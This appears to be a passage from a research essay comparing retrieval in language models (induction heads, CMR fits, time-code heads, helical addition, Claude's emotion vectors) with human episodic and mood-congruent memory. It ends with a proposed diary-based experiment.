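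Testing more base models, which have had no training as assistants, would also be useful. GPT-J and the version of GPT-2 that Vaidya and colleagues used are base models, but most of the newer models in these studies are not. An assistant might stay with one category of animal because people write lists that way or because assistant training rewarded tidy answers. Giving the same test to a model before and after assistant training would help distinguish these explanations.

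The most informative studies compare how well rival theories predict individual answers, instead of checking whether a curve has the right shape. Hofmann and colleagues did this for invented words, and Cao and colleagues plan to do it for the fan effect by fitting both ACT-R and a summed-similarity model to GPT-4.1's responses. Such comparisons can only identify the best of the theories tested. The example-based model that best described GPT-J still failed to match its answers on about 30% of the words for which the theories made different predictions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

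## Retrieval circuits found inside language models

When a language model reads a list of random words twice, it can often predict most of the second copy. Because the words are random, the model has to retrieve their order from its context window rather than rely on associations from its training. Researchers have traced much of this ability to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

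Suppose a model reads the list "lamp, river, coat, piano, bread" twice and has reached "coat" in the second copy. An induction head should now attend to "piano" in the first copy. But attention compares the contents of vectors, and the vector for "piano" doesn't initially contain the information that "coat" came before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to supply the link between the two words. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two circuits that small transformers use to do this.

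In a K-composition circuit, the earlier head changes the keys:

1. During the first copy, the earlier head attends from each word to the word just before it and copies that word's identity. The vector for "piano" now also records that "coat" came before it.
2. When "coat" appears again, the induction head uses "coat" as its query and compares it with these records. The best match is at "piano".
3. The induction head copies "piano" into the current vector, which makes "piano" a more probable next token.

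In a Q-composition circuit, the earlier head changes the query:

1. When "coat" appears again, the earlier head finds the first "coat" and copies its position, which is third in the list.
2. The induction head turns this into a query for the next position, the fourth. The best match is "piano".
3. The induction head copies "piano" as before.

Both circuits work for lists that nobody has ever written before, because they depend only on which words match and where they are.

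### Context drift and context reinstatement

People who have just recalled "coat" also tend to recall "piano" next, but they may well say "river" or "bread" instead. The context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model is one of the theories that attribute this pattern to a slowly changing mental context.

The change during the list is context drift. In a simple version of CMR, each new word updates the context like this:

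tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a vector for word i, tᵢ is the context after that word, and β sets how much each word changes the context. Setting ρ = √(1 − β²) keeps the context vector at length 1. If β is 0.6, ρ is 0.8, so each word enters the context with a weight of 0.6 and everything already there shrinks by a fifth. After "lamp, river, coat", the context contains 0.6 of "coat", 0.48 of "river", 0.384 of "lamp" and 0.512 of whatever came before the list. CMR associates each word with the context just before it, so it stores the next word, "piano", with this mixture.

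Context reinstatement happens when a person recalls a word. Recalling word j produces the input

c = (1 − γ)fⱼ + γtⱼ₋₁

which combines the word itself with the context in which CMR stored it. The number γ sets the balance between them. This input then updates the current context by the same rule as before, with c in place of fᵢ. CMR takes the dot product of the new context with the context stored for each word, and the word with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

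The table shows the scores when a person has just recalled "coat" and β is 0.6. For simplicity, it leaves out any context carried over from before that recall.

| Word | Match with "coat" itself | Match with the context before "coat" | Equal mixture (γ = 0.5) | Ideal induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| coat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
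| piano | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |
| bread | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 |

"Coat" entered the context only after the person had studied it, so it is part of the contexts stored with "piano" and "bread" but not those stored with earlier words. The context before "coat" is equally similar to the contexts of its neighbours on either side. With the mixture, words near "coat" therefore score higher than words further away in the same direction, and later words score higher than earlier ones, as in human recall.

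CMR and the induction head both select "piano". An ideal induction head matches CMR completely at one extreme setting, where β is 1 and γ is 0. Each word then replaces the whole context, so the context stored with "piano" is just "coat", and CMR recalls the list in its original order without skipping a word.

If the circuit uses Q-composition, its steps also correspond to CMR's. The circuit first retrieves the position of the earlier "coat", while CMR retrieves the context that preceded that word. The circuit then moves one position forward, while CMR adds "coat" to the retrieved context, which brings it closest to the context stored with "piano". CMR's two lookups have the form of attention without the softmax. K-composition corresponds less well, because it labels each word with its predecessor and doesn't retrieve a position or context.

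Even with Q-composition, CMR's context is a different kind of thing from a transformer's token positions. A transformer can mark every token's position at once, regardless of what the tokens are, whereas CMR must build its context one word at a time, and that context contains traces of the words. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that larger transformers might build something similar across their layers as they process text, but did not test this.

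### How closely attention heads fit the CMR model

Ji-An and colleagues looked for CMR-like behaviour in trained models using a list of 100 common words in random order, followed by the same list again. They tested GPT-2 small, eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. For each attention head, they measured the average attention score from a word in the second copy to its first occurrence and to the five words on each side of that occurrence. They then searched for the CMR settings that best reproduced this curve. The remaining error is the head's CMR distance.

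GPT-2's heads fell roughly into two groups, one with CMR distances around 0.1 and a more scattered one around 2.4. Ji-An and colleagues classified heads with distances below 0.5 as CMR-like and found them most often in the models' middle and later layers. Across all 12 models, the 20 strongest induction heads had an average CMR distance of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

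CMR's better fit than a bell curve is fairly weak evidence, since nobody proposes a bell curve as a theory of recall. CMR is also flexible enough to fit some heads that mainly attend to the earlier occurrence of the current word, though people don't choose the next word to recall this way. The CMR distance depends only on where a head attends, so it can't distinguish Q-composition from K-composition. The close step-by-step match with CMR is a mathematical result about one circuit, and the measurements show only that many heads have a CMR-like attention curve.

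In the most CMR-like heads, the fitted values of β were high but below 1, both for studying the list and for recalling it, and were in a similar range to those fitted to people. Both values rose early in the training of the Pythia models, while the models' predictions of the repeated list were improving quickly. People who recall more words also tend to have sharper curves with a stronger forward preference.

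A β below 1 helps people because, if they stored "piano" badly, the context may still lead them to "bread" and recall can continue. The benefit to a transformer is less obvious, since its record of earlier tokens doesn't fade. Phrases in ordinary text often recur with a word changed or missing, so keeping the neighbouring words available may help. The match between attention scores and human recall is limited to the shape of the curves, because the two covered different ranges and a separate parameter adjusted for the difference.

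Ji-An and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distances and tested the models on 2,000 passages of web text. Models normally predict the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th because they have more context. In most models, disabling the CMR-like heads reduced this advantage more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B, and weaker in the Pythia models, which gained less from context to begin with.

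This shows that the heads help models use context, but not that they help because they resemble human recall. A head may do several things, and disabling it stops all of them. Other heads can compensate for a missing one, so an ablation may understate what that head normally does.

### Models' preference for the next word

Later experiments found a clearer difference from human recall. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch and measured their attention during training. They counted a head as an induction head if, when a word repeated, the head attended most to the word right after its first occurrence, out of all the words within ten places of that occurrence. Before training, four of the smaller model's 144 heads met this criterion by chance. After training on Wikipedia articles, 20 did, and their average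 induction score had more than tripled.

In these heads, attention fell off gradually over the words after the repeated one, with no similar slope over the words before it. In most of the heads, the extra attention fell by nearly two thirds within just two to four words. When people recall an item, they tend to recall others that came near it, both before and after, and this effect appears over a wide range of timescales, up to hundreds of seconds.

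Mistry and colleagues also varied the strength of the signal that marks each token's position. Without that signal, the smaller model predicted Wikipedia text about as well as before but had six induction heads instead of 20. The training text was the same, so at least some of the resemblance to human recall depended on the engineers' choice of architecture.

To test whether attention affected the models' predictions, the researchers showed them 500 words in random order and then repeated a word from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the word that had originally followed it rose roughly tenfold. Disabling the heads with high induction scores, about 5% of the total, removed this preference, while disabling the same number of other heads had much less effect.

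In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers repeated the test on larger models. They used Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both before and after training as assistants. They averaged the results over 5,000 random word orders so that associations between words such as "blue" and "sky" would cancel out.

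After recalling a word from a list, people are most likely to recall the one that followed it, then the one before it, then the one two places later, and so on outwards. Most of the models had a single peak at the following word and almost no preference for other neighbours. The two Llama models showed little preference for any position, while the base version of Mistral tended to repeat the word itself. The peaks were also low, with the base version of Gemma giving the following word a probability of about 7% and the base version of Qwen less than 0.2%.

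Induction heads again accounted for much of the preference. The assistant version of Mistral gave the next word a probability of 4.3% with one induction head disabled and 1.4% with 100 disabled. Disabling 100 random heads instead gave a probability of 6.9%, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against repeating the list. In the base version of Gemma, however, disabling 100 random heads also removed most of the preference.

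In another test, the prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. An exact copy followed each of the first nine, and the model had to copy the tenth. The assistant version of Llama, which had shown almost no preference in the earlier test, gave the correct next letter a probability of 98%. Its flat curve in the earlier test therefore didn't mean that it had lost information about the order. The probability fell to 28% when 50 induction heads were disabled and to 90% when 50 random heads were disabled. With 100 heads of either kind disabled, performance was very poor.

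Part of the disagreement with Ji-An and colleagues arises because they fitted CMR to attention scores before the softmax. The softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If "piano" scores five points higher than "river", it gets about 148 times as much attention. A head's scores can therefore form a human-like curve even if the head passes on almost nothing except the next word.

The tasks also differ. In free recall, people can say the words on a list in any order without penalty. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues. When part of a list appears again, the most likely continuation is the next word on the list, and giving probability to other neighbours mostly makes the prediction worse. The training task alone could explain why models favour the next word more sharply than people do.

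*Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that temporal biases help models distinguish between episodes in a prompt that share some of the same content, where meaning alone isn't enough. It tested transformers, which can attend to all of the text, and state-space models, which carry forward a summary of it. People need to make similar distinctions, such as remembering which of two dinners with the same friends included an argument.

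### From recall curves to the brain

As with MINERVA 2, even a perfect fit to CMR would connect an attention head to human memory only indirectly. Psychologists developed CMR to explain the order in which people recall words, but the brain may produce that order by a different mechanism.

Brain research gives some support to the idea that recall reinstates context. Mistry and colleagues cite studies in which brain activity during recall partly returned to its state when the person first encountered the item. Bajaj and colleagues cite evidence that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, have trouble recovering the temporal context of a memory. These findings don't show that CMR's equations are correct or that the brain works like an attention head.

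Ji-An and colleagues suggest that synapses in the hippocampus could store the associations between words and contexts. In a broader comparison, they match attention layers to the hippocampus and feed-forward layers to the cortex. These are proposals, and their experiments included no brain data.

They also propose K-composition and Q-composition as possible alternatives to CMR for explaining human memory, with position signals coming from brain cells that fire periodically across space and time. This possibility weakens the inference that the brain uses CMR, because recall order can't be used to tell which mechanism people use if all three could explain it.

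### Remembering the order of events in a novel

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) studied memory for a whole book. The researchers recruited members of the reading site Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. Each reader saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages and judged which came first in the book. After excluding anyone who got more than one of four simple plot questions wrong, the researchers had 990 judgements from 97 readers.

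The researchers gave the same task to the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the full novel, about 60,000 words, followed by two passages and the question. They removed chapter numbers and similar clues, and asked each question twice, swapping the labels the second time so that a preference for answering "A" wouldn't affect the result. They compared people and models on the 296 pairs of passages that both had judged.

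The readers' accuracy was close to chance when the passages were near each other in the book, and rose as the distance grew. Both models showed the same distance effect, and reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from the readers' at any distance. The larger model was significantly more accurate than the readers only when the passages were between 16,000 and 24,000 words apart.

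The models' errors are surprising because the whole book was in their context window and they usually repeat lists far better than people do. Evidently, a model that finds a passage doesn't automatically get an exact page number to compare with another passage's.

The distance effect doesn't show whether people or models judge order by retrieving a signal of when each passage occurred or by working it out from the story. For example, a detective must find a body before investigating the death. To separate these explanations, Pink and colleagues divided the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks to make four new versions. They tested both models on 600 pairs of passages from each version.

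Shuffling destroyed most of the plot but did not significantly change the models' accuracy. The models still did better with passages that were further apart. This suggests that they mainly used a positional signal rather than the logic of the story. It also makes it unlikely that they relied on having seen the novel in training, because the shuffled versions were new.

Nobody ran this control on people, since few would read a shuffled novel. Readers who had finished the book days or weeks earlier may have relied much more on the plot than the models did. The control therefore shows how the models probably solved the task, but not whether people solved it the same way.

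Pink and colleagues looked for an attention head whose activity reflected the order in which the model had read the passages, both when it first read a passage and when the passage appeared again in the question. They had the models read 60,000 random nouns. For each head, they found the direction in its activity along which passages differed most and checked whether the passages lay along it in that order. They then tested the directions on the shuffled novels and a transcript of a British parliamentary debate.

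One head stood out in each model, head 11 in layer 8 of the smaller model and head 21 in layer 14 of the larger one. When a passage reappears, the head attends strongly to the passage's original place in the text, with 64% of its attention there in the smaller model and 39% in the larger. It then retrieves a value that includes a time code, a number that tracks how far through the text the passage occurred. Other parts of the model presumably compare the two passages' codes to determine which came first.

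To test whether the model relied on the head's time code, the researchers removed it from the head's output, but only while the model was processing the two passages in the question, so the model could still read the novel normally. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance. In the smaller model, they repeated the test on every head, and this was the only one whose time code the model needed to do well. In the larger model, they tested 180 heads, and removing the time codes of some others improved accuracy.

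Strengthening the time code also raised accuracy, by up to 9% when the researchers multiplied it by 1.75 in the smaller model. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the time code than an ablation alone, because damaging part of a network can disrupt many things, while strengthening a signal the model doesn't use is unlikely to improve performance.

Preliminary evidence suggests that the result extends to some other models and tasks. With much shorter texts, disabling a single head reduced accuracy from 60% to 50% in a Mistral model and from 65% to 60% in a Qwen model. The smaller Llama model could also put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. Disabling its time-code head reduced the correlation between its order and the true one from 0.63 to 0.54 for a 500-word text, and from 0.31 to 0.11 for a 25,000-word text. The model may have other ways to judge order over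 short distances.

The time code seems to be learned. It remained when the researchers switched off the model's built-in position signal, and an untrained version of the model had very little of it. These results don't show whether a model needs human text to learn such a code.

These findings support a similarity in one step of the algorithm, since both CMR and the Llama models first find an item and then retrieve information about when it occurred. They retrieve different information, however. CMR's context is a mixture of recent words, so it depends on what those words were. The Llama code works for random nouns, a novel and a parliamentary debate, which makes it more like a clock. Pink and colleagues suggest comparing it with cells in and around the hippocampus whose activity changes steadily over time.

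The distance effect is weaker evidence, because any system that places events on a slightly inaccurate timeline will confuse nearby events more often than distant ones. Better evidence would come from checking whether models and readers make mistakes on the same pairs of passages. Pink and colleagues leave understanding and improving the agreement between models and readers to future work.

### Addition by a method nobody teaches

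The case for convergence rests on the assumption that a network trained to predict human text will do better if it models the mental processes behind the text. Addition is a counterexample. Many texts explain how to add two numbers by starting with the ones and carrying to the tens. Language models learn to give this explanation, but the models that researchers have examined add in other ways.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Each model represented a number by its size, along a line, and by its position on several circles. Positions on these circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

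To add two numbers, the models combine their angles, much as someone might work out what a clock will show in five hours. In 36 + 59, the 36 is six tenths of the way around the circle that repeats every 10, at 216 degrees, and the 59 is nine tenths of the way around, at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends halfway around the circle, so the last digit of the answer is 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the angle for 95.

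Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps in most detail in GPT-J, and none of them involves carrying a one. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the answer, and later layers convert this into a token.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and replacing its activity for that number with a helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's actual activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial, which lacks the helix's circular components, raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses to add. It fits some other tasks less well, including multiplication and solving simple equations, so it probably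 isn't the only way the models represent numbers.

Other researchers have argued that language models add using a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. In both accounts, the models don't use the method taught in schools. The two accounts may describe the same networks at different levels of detail, or one may be wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two routes at once, although it described its method as carrying. For 36 + 59, one route estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out from the final 6 and 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95.

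The model's method partly resembles the human one, because many people also know by heart that 6 plus 9 is 15. People also estimate sums, though they seldom recall and estimate at the same time and combine the results. The clearest mismatch is between how the model adds and how it explains addition. It seems to have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to have learned addition itself separately, through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate.

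Defenders of convergence could reply that addition is an unfair test. Most sums in ordinary text show only the numbers and the answer, so they give little evidence of how anyone calculated it. Many come from calculators and spreadsheets. Researchers found that the part of Claude that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, and in citations where the model must work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Training a network to predict such text rewards correct answers however the network reaches them. A diarist's choice of which memory to mention next may reveal more about how she recalls things than a sum reveals about how someone calculated it.

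Carrying is also a technique for people who work on paper and can attend to only a few digits at a time. A transformer can process both numbers in parallel, so it gains little from a method designed around that limit. Similarly, a transformer can often find the next word by direct matching, so it may not need a slowly changing context for memory.

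## Whether emotional likeness guides what is recalled

In 1981 the psychologist Gordon Bower proposed a mechanism by which a sad remark could bring back a sad memory. In his theory, memory is a network of linked units, and each emotion has its own unit. When something happens to you while you are sad, a link forms between the event and the unit for sadness. Becoming sad again activates that unit, and the activation spreads along its links, which makes the linked events easier to recall. When the dinner guest hears about a funeral, activation would spread to her memory of the winter her father died from both the subject of death and the sadness the remark causes.

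Bower expected an active emotion to bias free association, fantasies and the way people categorise what they perceive, as well as recall. Sad readers paid more attention to sad material, identified with a sad character in a story and remembered more about that character.

The theory predicts mood-congruent memory, as when a sad person remembers a funeral. It also predicts mood-dependent memory, which *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory* defines separately. In mood-dependent memory, people recall something better if they are in the same mood as when they learned it, even if the material is neutral. Someone who memorised a list of kitchen utensils while sad would remember more of it when sad again than in a different mood.

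### How reliable the effects are in people

The evidence for mood-congruent memory is stronger. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) reviewed experiments that induced a mood in healthy people. These often found that people remembered material more accurately when it matched their mood, or were more likely to recall events from their own lives that matched it. Some found that people falsely remembered items that matched their mood.

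Similarly, people with depressed mood reliably recall more of the depressing material on tests that require them to remember. Studies of implicit memory, which affects behaviour without deliberate recall, had produced mixed results. *A meta-analytic review of mood-congruent implicit memory in depressed mood* (2014) combined 20 of these studies and found a bias towards negative information in implicit memory too.

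The effect does not always appear, and it sometimes reverses. *Recognition memory for pictorial material in subclinical depression* reports that mildly depressed people had no advantage in remembering negative pictures, and notes that the effect appears mainly when people relate the material to themselves. *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency* describes experiments by Parrott and Sabini in which people in a sad mood recalled happier memories than people in a happy mood did. Faul and LaBar connect such reversals with mood repair, in which people use pleasant memories to cheer themselves up.

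Mood-dependent memory is much less reliable. Early experiments failed about as often as they succeeded, and even exact repetitions gave varying results. The effect seems stronger when people have to come up with both the material and the cues themselves. In *Mood dependent memory for events of the personal past* (1994), people in a pleasant or unpleasant mood thought of events from their lives in response to neutral nouns, then later tried to recall those events in the same mood or the other one. Mood-dependent memory appeared in all three experiments.

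The mood may also have to be real. *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?* describes students who acted happy or sad while recounting personal events. Two days later, they recalled the events while acting the same mood or the opposite one. The students showed a different kind of mood-congruent memory from people in an earlier study whose moods had really been changed, and they showed no mood-dependent memory. This makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers tell a language model to act sad.

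### Nearest neighbours in feeling

In Bower's network theory, recall depends on how strongly an event is linked to an emotion. The theory doesn't require nearest-neighbour retrieval, in which each memory has a position in a space of emotions and the system returns the one closest to the present mood.

A simple associative network and a nearest-neighbour search can retrieve different memories for the same mood. Suppose that sadness runs from 0 to 1, and that a mildly sad person (0.3) remembers two train journeys, one to a parent's deathbed (0.9) and one on which they missed a party (0.3). In the network, each memory's activation might be the strength of the mood times the strength of the link between them. If each link is as strong as the event was sad, the deathbed gets 0.27 and the party 0.09, so the person recalls the deathbed. The search returns the missed party, because its sadness matches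 the mood exactly and the deathbed's differs by 0.6. Attention can behave like either method, depending on whether the keys have equal length.

A defender of the network theory could add separate units for disappointment and grief, with links between similar emotions. With enough units and links, a network could imitate a nearest-neighbour search. Evidence that sad people recall sad things therefore can't show which of the two mechanisms they use.

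It is also unclear which dimensions the space should have. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how intense or activated they are). These two dimensions may not be enough, because people remember disgusting pictures better than frightening ones, and sadness and anger draw attention to different parts of a story. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) proposes that people construct emotions by using learned concepts to interpret their bodily sensations, and that these concepts may affect memory too. A language model could learn such concepts from text, but it has no bodily sensations to interpret.

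A third account, *A Retrieved Context Model of the Emotional Modulation of Memory* by Talmi, Lohnas and Daw, extends the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of free recall. It gives emotional items a shared feature, which becomes part of the drifting context stored with each item. Recalling one emotional item then brings back an emotional context, which helps cue other emotional items. The model fits the evidence better when it also assumes that people pay more attention to emotional items during study.

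This account predicts that people will recall emotional items in clusters, even if their mood never changes. Long, Danoff and Kahana (2015) tested this in *Recall dynamics reveal the retrieval of emotional context*, using lists of mostly neutral words to avoid affecting people's moods. After recalling an emotional word, people were more likely to recall another emotional word than a neutral one. Emotional words also tend to be related in meaning, but Talmi and colleagues report that the clustering remained after controlling for a measure of semantic similarity. That is fairly good evidence that emotional similarity itself helps determine what people recall, although no such measure captures everything two words have in common.

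### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence that a language model represents emotions comes from Anthropic, where Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and found a vector for each one:

1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, with a character who experiences it. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion.
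2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story and averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. Because every emotion had stories on the same topics, this should remove most of what belongs to the topics.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral text.

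The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The sadness vector was active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning, though the message never mentioned sadness. In another test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the model's later layers.

Claude's emotion vectors are arranged much as people arrange emotions. Fear is close to anxiety, and joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. The direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 26% of their variation, and the next for 15%. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising,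 since much simpler models of word meaning might produce the same structure. Claude therefore represents some emotions as closer together than others, but this doesn't show whether it uses that closeness to recall memories.

The vectors do influence choices. The researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

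Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read roughly half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effects of steering closely followed the original correlations.

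Emotion vectors can affect which of two options Claude selects. But both options were in the question, so Claude didn't have to recall either.

### A model without a lasting mood

In people, a mood outlasts the event that caused it. Cohen (2023), in *A Memory-Based Theory of Emotional Disorders*, had people with and without depression or an anxiety disorder report their emotional responses to events for a week. Recent bad events reduced people's pleasure in new good events and made new bad ones feel worse.

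Sofroniew and colleagues found no equivalent in Claude. Its emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words and to what is likely to come next. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going well or badly, then described an anniversary party in exactly the same words. The "happy" vector's activation differed only slightly between the two versions while Claude read about the party, but the difference grew large again just before Claude replied. The vectors also distinguish between speakers. When a user expressed distress, the "loving" vector became more active as Claude prepared its answer, so a sad message doesn't simply make Claude's reply sad.

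The researchers also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else. When the character was discussing a neutral topic, the classifier identified the emotion 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

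The model can still recover an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant. If a text describes one friend as calm and another as upset, a later "her" that refers to the calm friend reactivates the vector for calm, while activation of the vector for the other friend's emotion stays low. The model does this through attention. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting emotional state may exist only as information the model can retrieve this way.

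This could be enough for something like mood-congruent memory. If a conversation began with bad news, the model could attend to that news many pages later, and the news could influence what else the model retrieves. But the experiment with the two friends shows retrieval in the opposite direction. The word "her" identifies a person, and the model then retrieves that person's emotion. In mood-congruent memory, the emotion has to help find the person or event. The friend's calmness is in the value that attention retrieves, whereas mood-congruent memory needs emotion in the queries and keys, where it can affect what the model retrieves. Bower's network doesn't need this distinction if activation can travel both ways along a link.

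### Asking a steered model for memories

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, gave language models tests based on those psychologists use to study mood and memory. They induced emotions by instructing the models, training them further or adding emotion vectors to their activity. In one test, the models had to give an autobiographical memory. In another, they had to recall words from a list of positive and negative ones.

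The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. In three open-ended tests, the model recounted memories, described its feelings and interpreted ambiguous situations, and GPT-4o judged which emotion each answer expressed. Instructing the model and showing it examples of the emotion worked best, with 87.3% of answers across the three tests expressing the intended emotion. Adding a vector at two middle layers achieved about 75%. Three other models showed the same general pattern.

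These results can't show mood-congruent recall, because the memories were fictional. The model had no childhood to recall, so it wrote a new story, and a model steered towards sadness will write a sad story about almost anything. The results are closer to another of Bower's predictions, that emotions bias fantasies and free association. We would also expect them from the actress argument, since a good imitation of a sad person includes sad memories.

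The word lists are a better test because they give the model something to retrieve. But steering can affect the answer without affecting retrieval. In Claude, the vector for sadness directly raises the probability of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". A model steered this way might produce more sad words from a list because it has become more likely to produce any sad word. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scored the words by how close they were to the intended emotion, which doesn't distinguish a change in retrieval from a change in output. Counting the sad words that the model "recalled" but that were never on the list could help distinguish them. If those increased as much as the sad words on the list, the bias would probably be in the output rather than in retrieval.

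Another problem is that a model told to be sad is in much the same position as the students who acted sad, whose recall differed from that of people in real moods. Adding a vector avoids the instruction, but the result may not resemble a human mood.

### Putting old emotions back

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) describes a system in which a small model's stored emotions affect how it responds to new situations. In Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google, Glover identified 310 features of the activity at layer 22 that responded to emotional text but not to neutral text. For each experience, the system stores a record of the setting, taken from layer 7, and a vector built from the features that most distinguish that experience's activity at layer 22. When a new setting resembles that of a stored experience, the system adds that experience's vector to the model's activity.

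The model received six experiences, three bad ones in an abandoned warehouse district and three pleasant ones in a sunny market. It then continued stories set in seven places that resembled the warehouses to varying degrees. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening the continuations were and was not told which had used the stored emotions. On a dark residential street, the stored emotion raised the average threat rating from 3.45 to 4.88 out of 10. In the market, it lowered the rating from 2.45 to 1.80.

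A second experiment tested decisions. The model had to choose between a blue path, on which earlier travellers had come to harm, and a safe red one. It had a strong preference for blue to begin with. Glover compared the stored emotion with a written summary of what had happened before:

| What the model received | Rise in threat rating per step of similarity | Choices of the safe path |
|---|---|---|
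| Nothing | 0.56 | 20% |
| Stored emotion | 0.80 | 22% |
| Written summary | 1.20 | 52% |
| Both | 1.13 | 80% |

The stored emotion alone changed the stories but not the decisions. Combined with the summary, it made safe choices more common than the summary alone did. Glover compares this to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who lacked the usual emotional signals and often chose options they understood were bad. The comparison is tentative, because each condition had only 40 choices and the vector had to be four times as strong as in the stories. At that strength, about half of the model's responses drifted into unrelated narratives.

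Glover writes that such memories would become active when a situation "feels like" an earlier one that went badly. But this system matches situations at layer 7, because that is where the model represents the setting, and the emotion comes back only after the match. Feeling therefore plays no part in finding the memory. As with the two friends in the experiment on Claude, content retrieves emotion. Glover added both the matching and the return of the emotion to the model, so the results show what a model can do with a stored emotion, but they are little evidence of whether training on human text produces such a memory.

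An engineer could reverse the design by matching experiences on their emotions and returning their settings. This nearest-neighbour retrieval by emotion would show what the effect looks like when it is certainly present. The question is whether an unmodified model trained on human data does something similar when the stored items are equally relevant to the topic.

### A test for an unmodified model

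To answer that, an experiment needs stored items that differ in feeling and as little else as possible. Single words are hard to match. As *Semantic centrality and emotional valence contribute to word memorability* points out, "champagne" and "wedding" are similar in meaning as well as both being positive, while "champagne" and "serenity" share little except being positive. Short diary entries are easier to control. A prompt could include many pairs like this one, mixed with neutral entries:

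- On the train to Leeds, my sister rang to say that the tumour had grown.
- On the train to Derby, my sister rang to say that the tumour had shrunk.

The two entries have the same subject, and neither contains an emotional word. The emotion vectors should still respond differently to them, since they responded to a change in the dose of a painkiller. The researchers would swap the towns and vary the order of the entries across prompts, so that the sad entry did not always have the same town or position.

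The model would then read a passage meant to induce a mood, on a subject that isn't in the diary. The passage might describe a garden that dies in a late frost, or one that survives it. Finally, the diary would continue: "I keep thinking of the day my sister rang, when I was on the train to". The next word should be Leeds or Derby. The towns are emotionally neutral, so a general tendency to produce sad words wouldn't favour either.

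Let S be the probability of the town from the sad entry and H the probability of the town from the happy one. The effect of mood is then:

log(S/H) after the sad passage − log(S/H) after the happy passage

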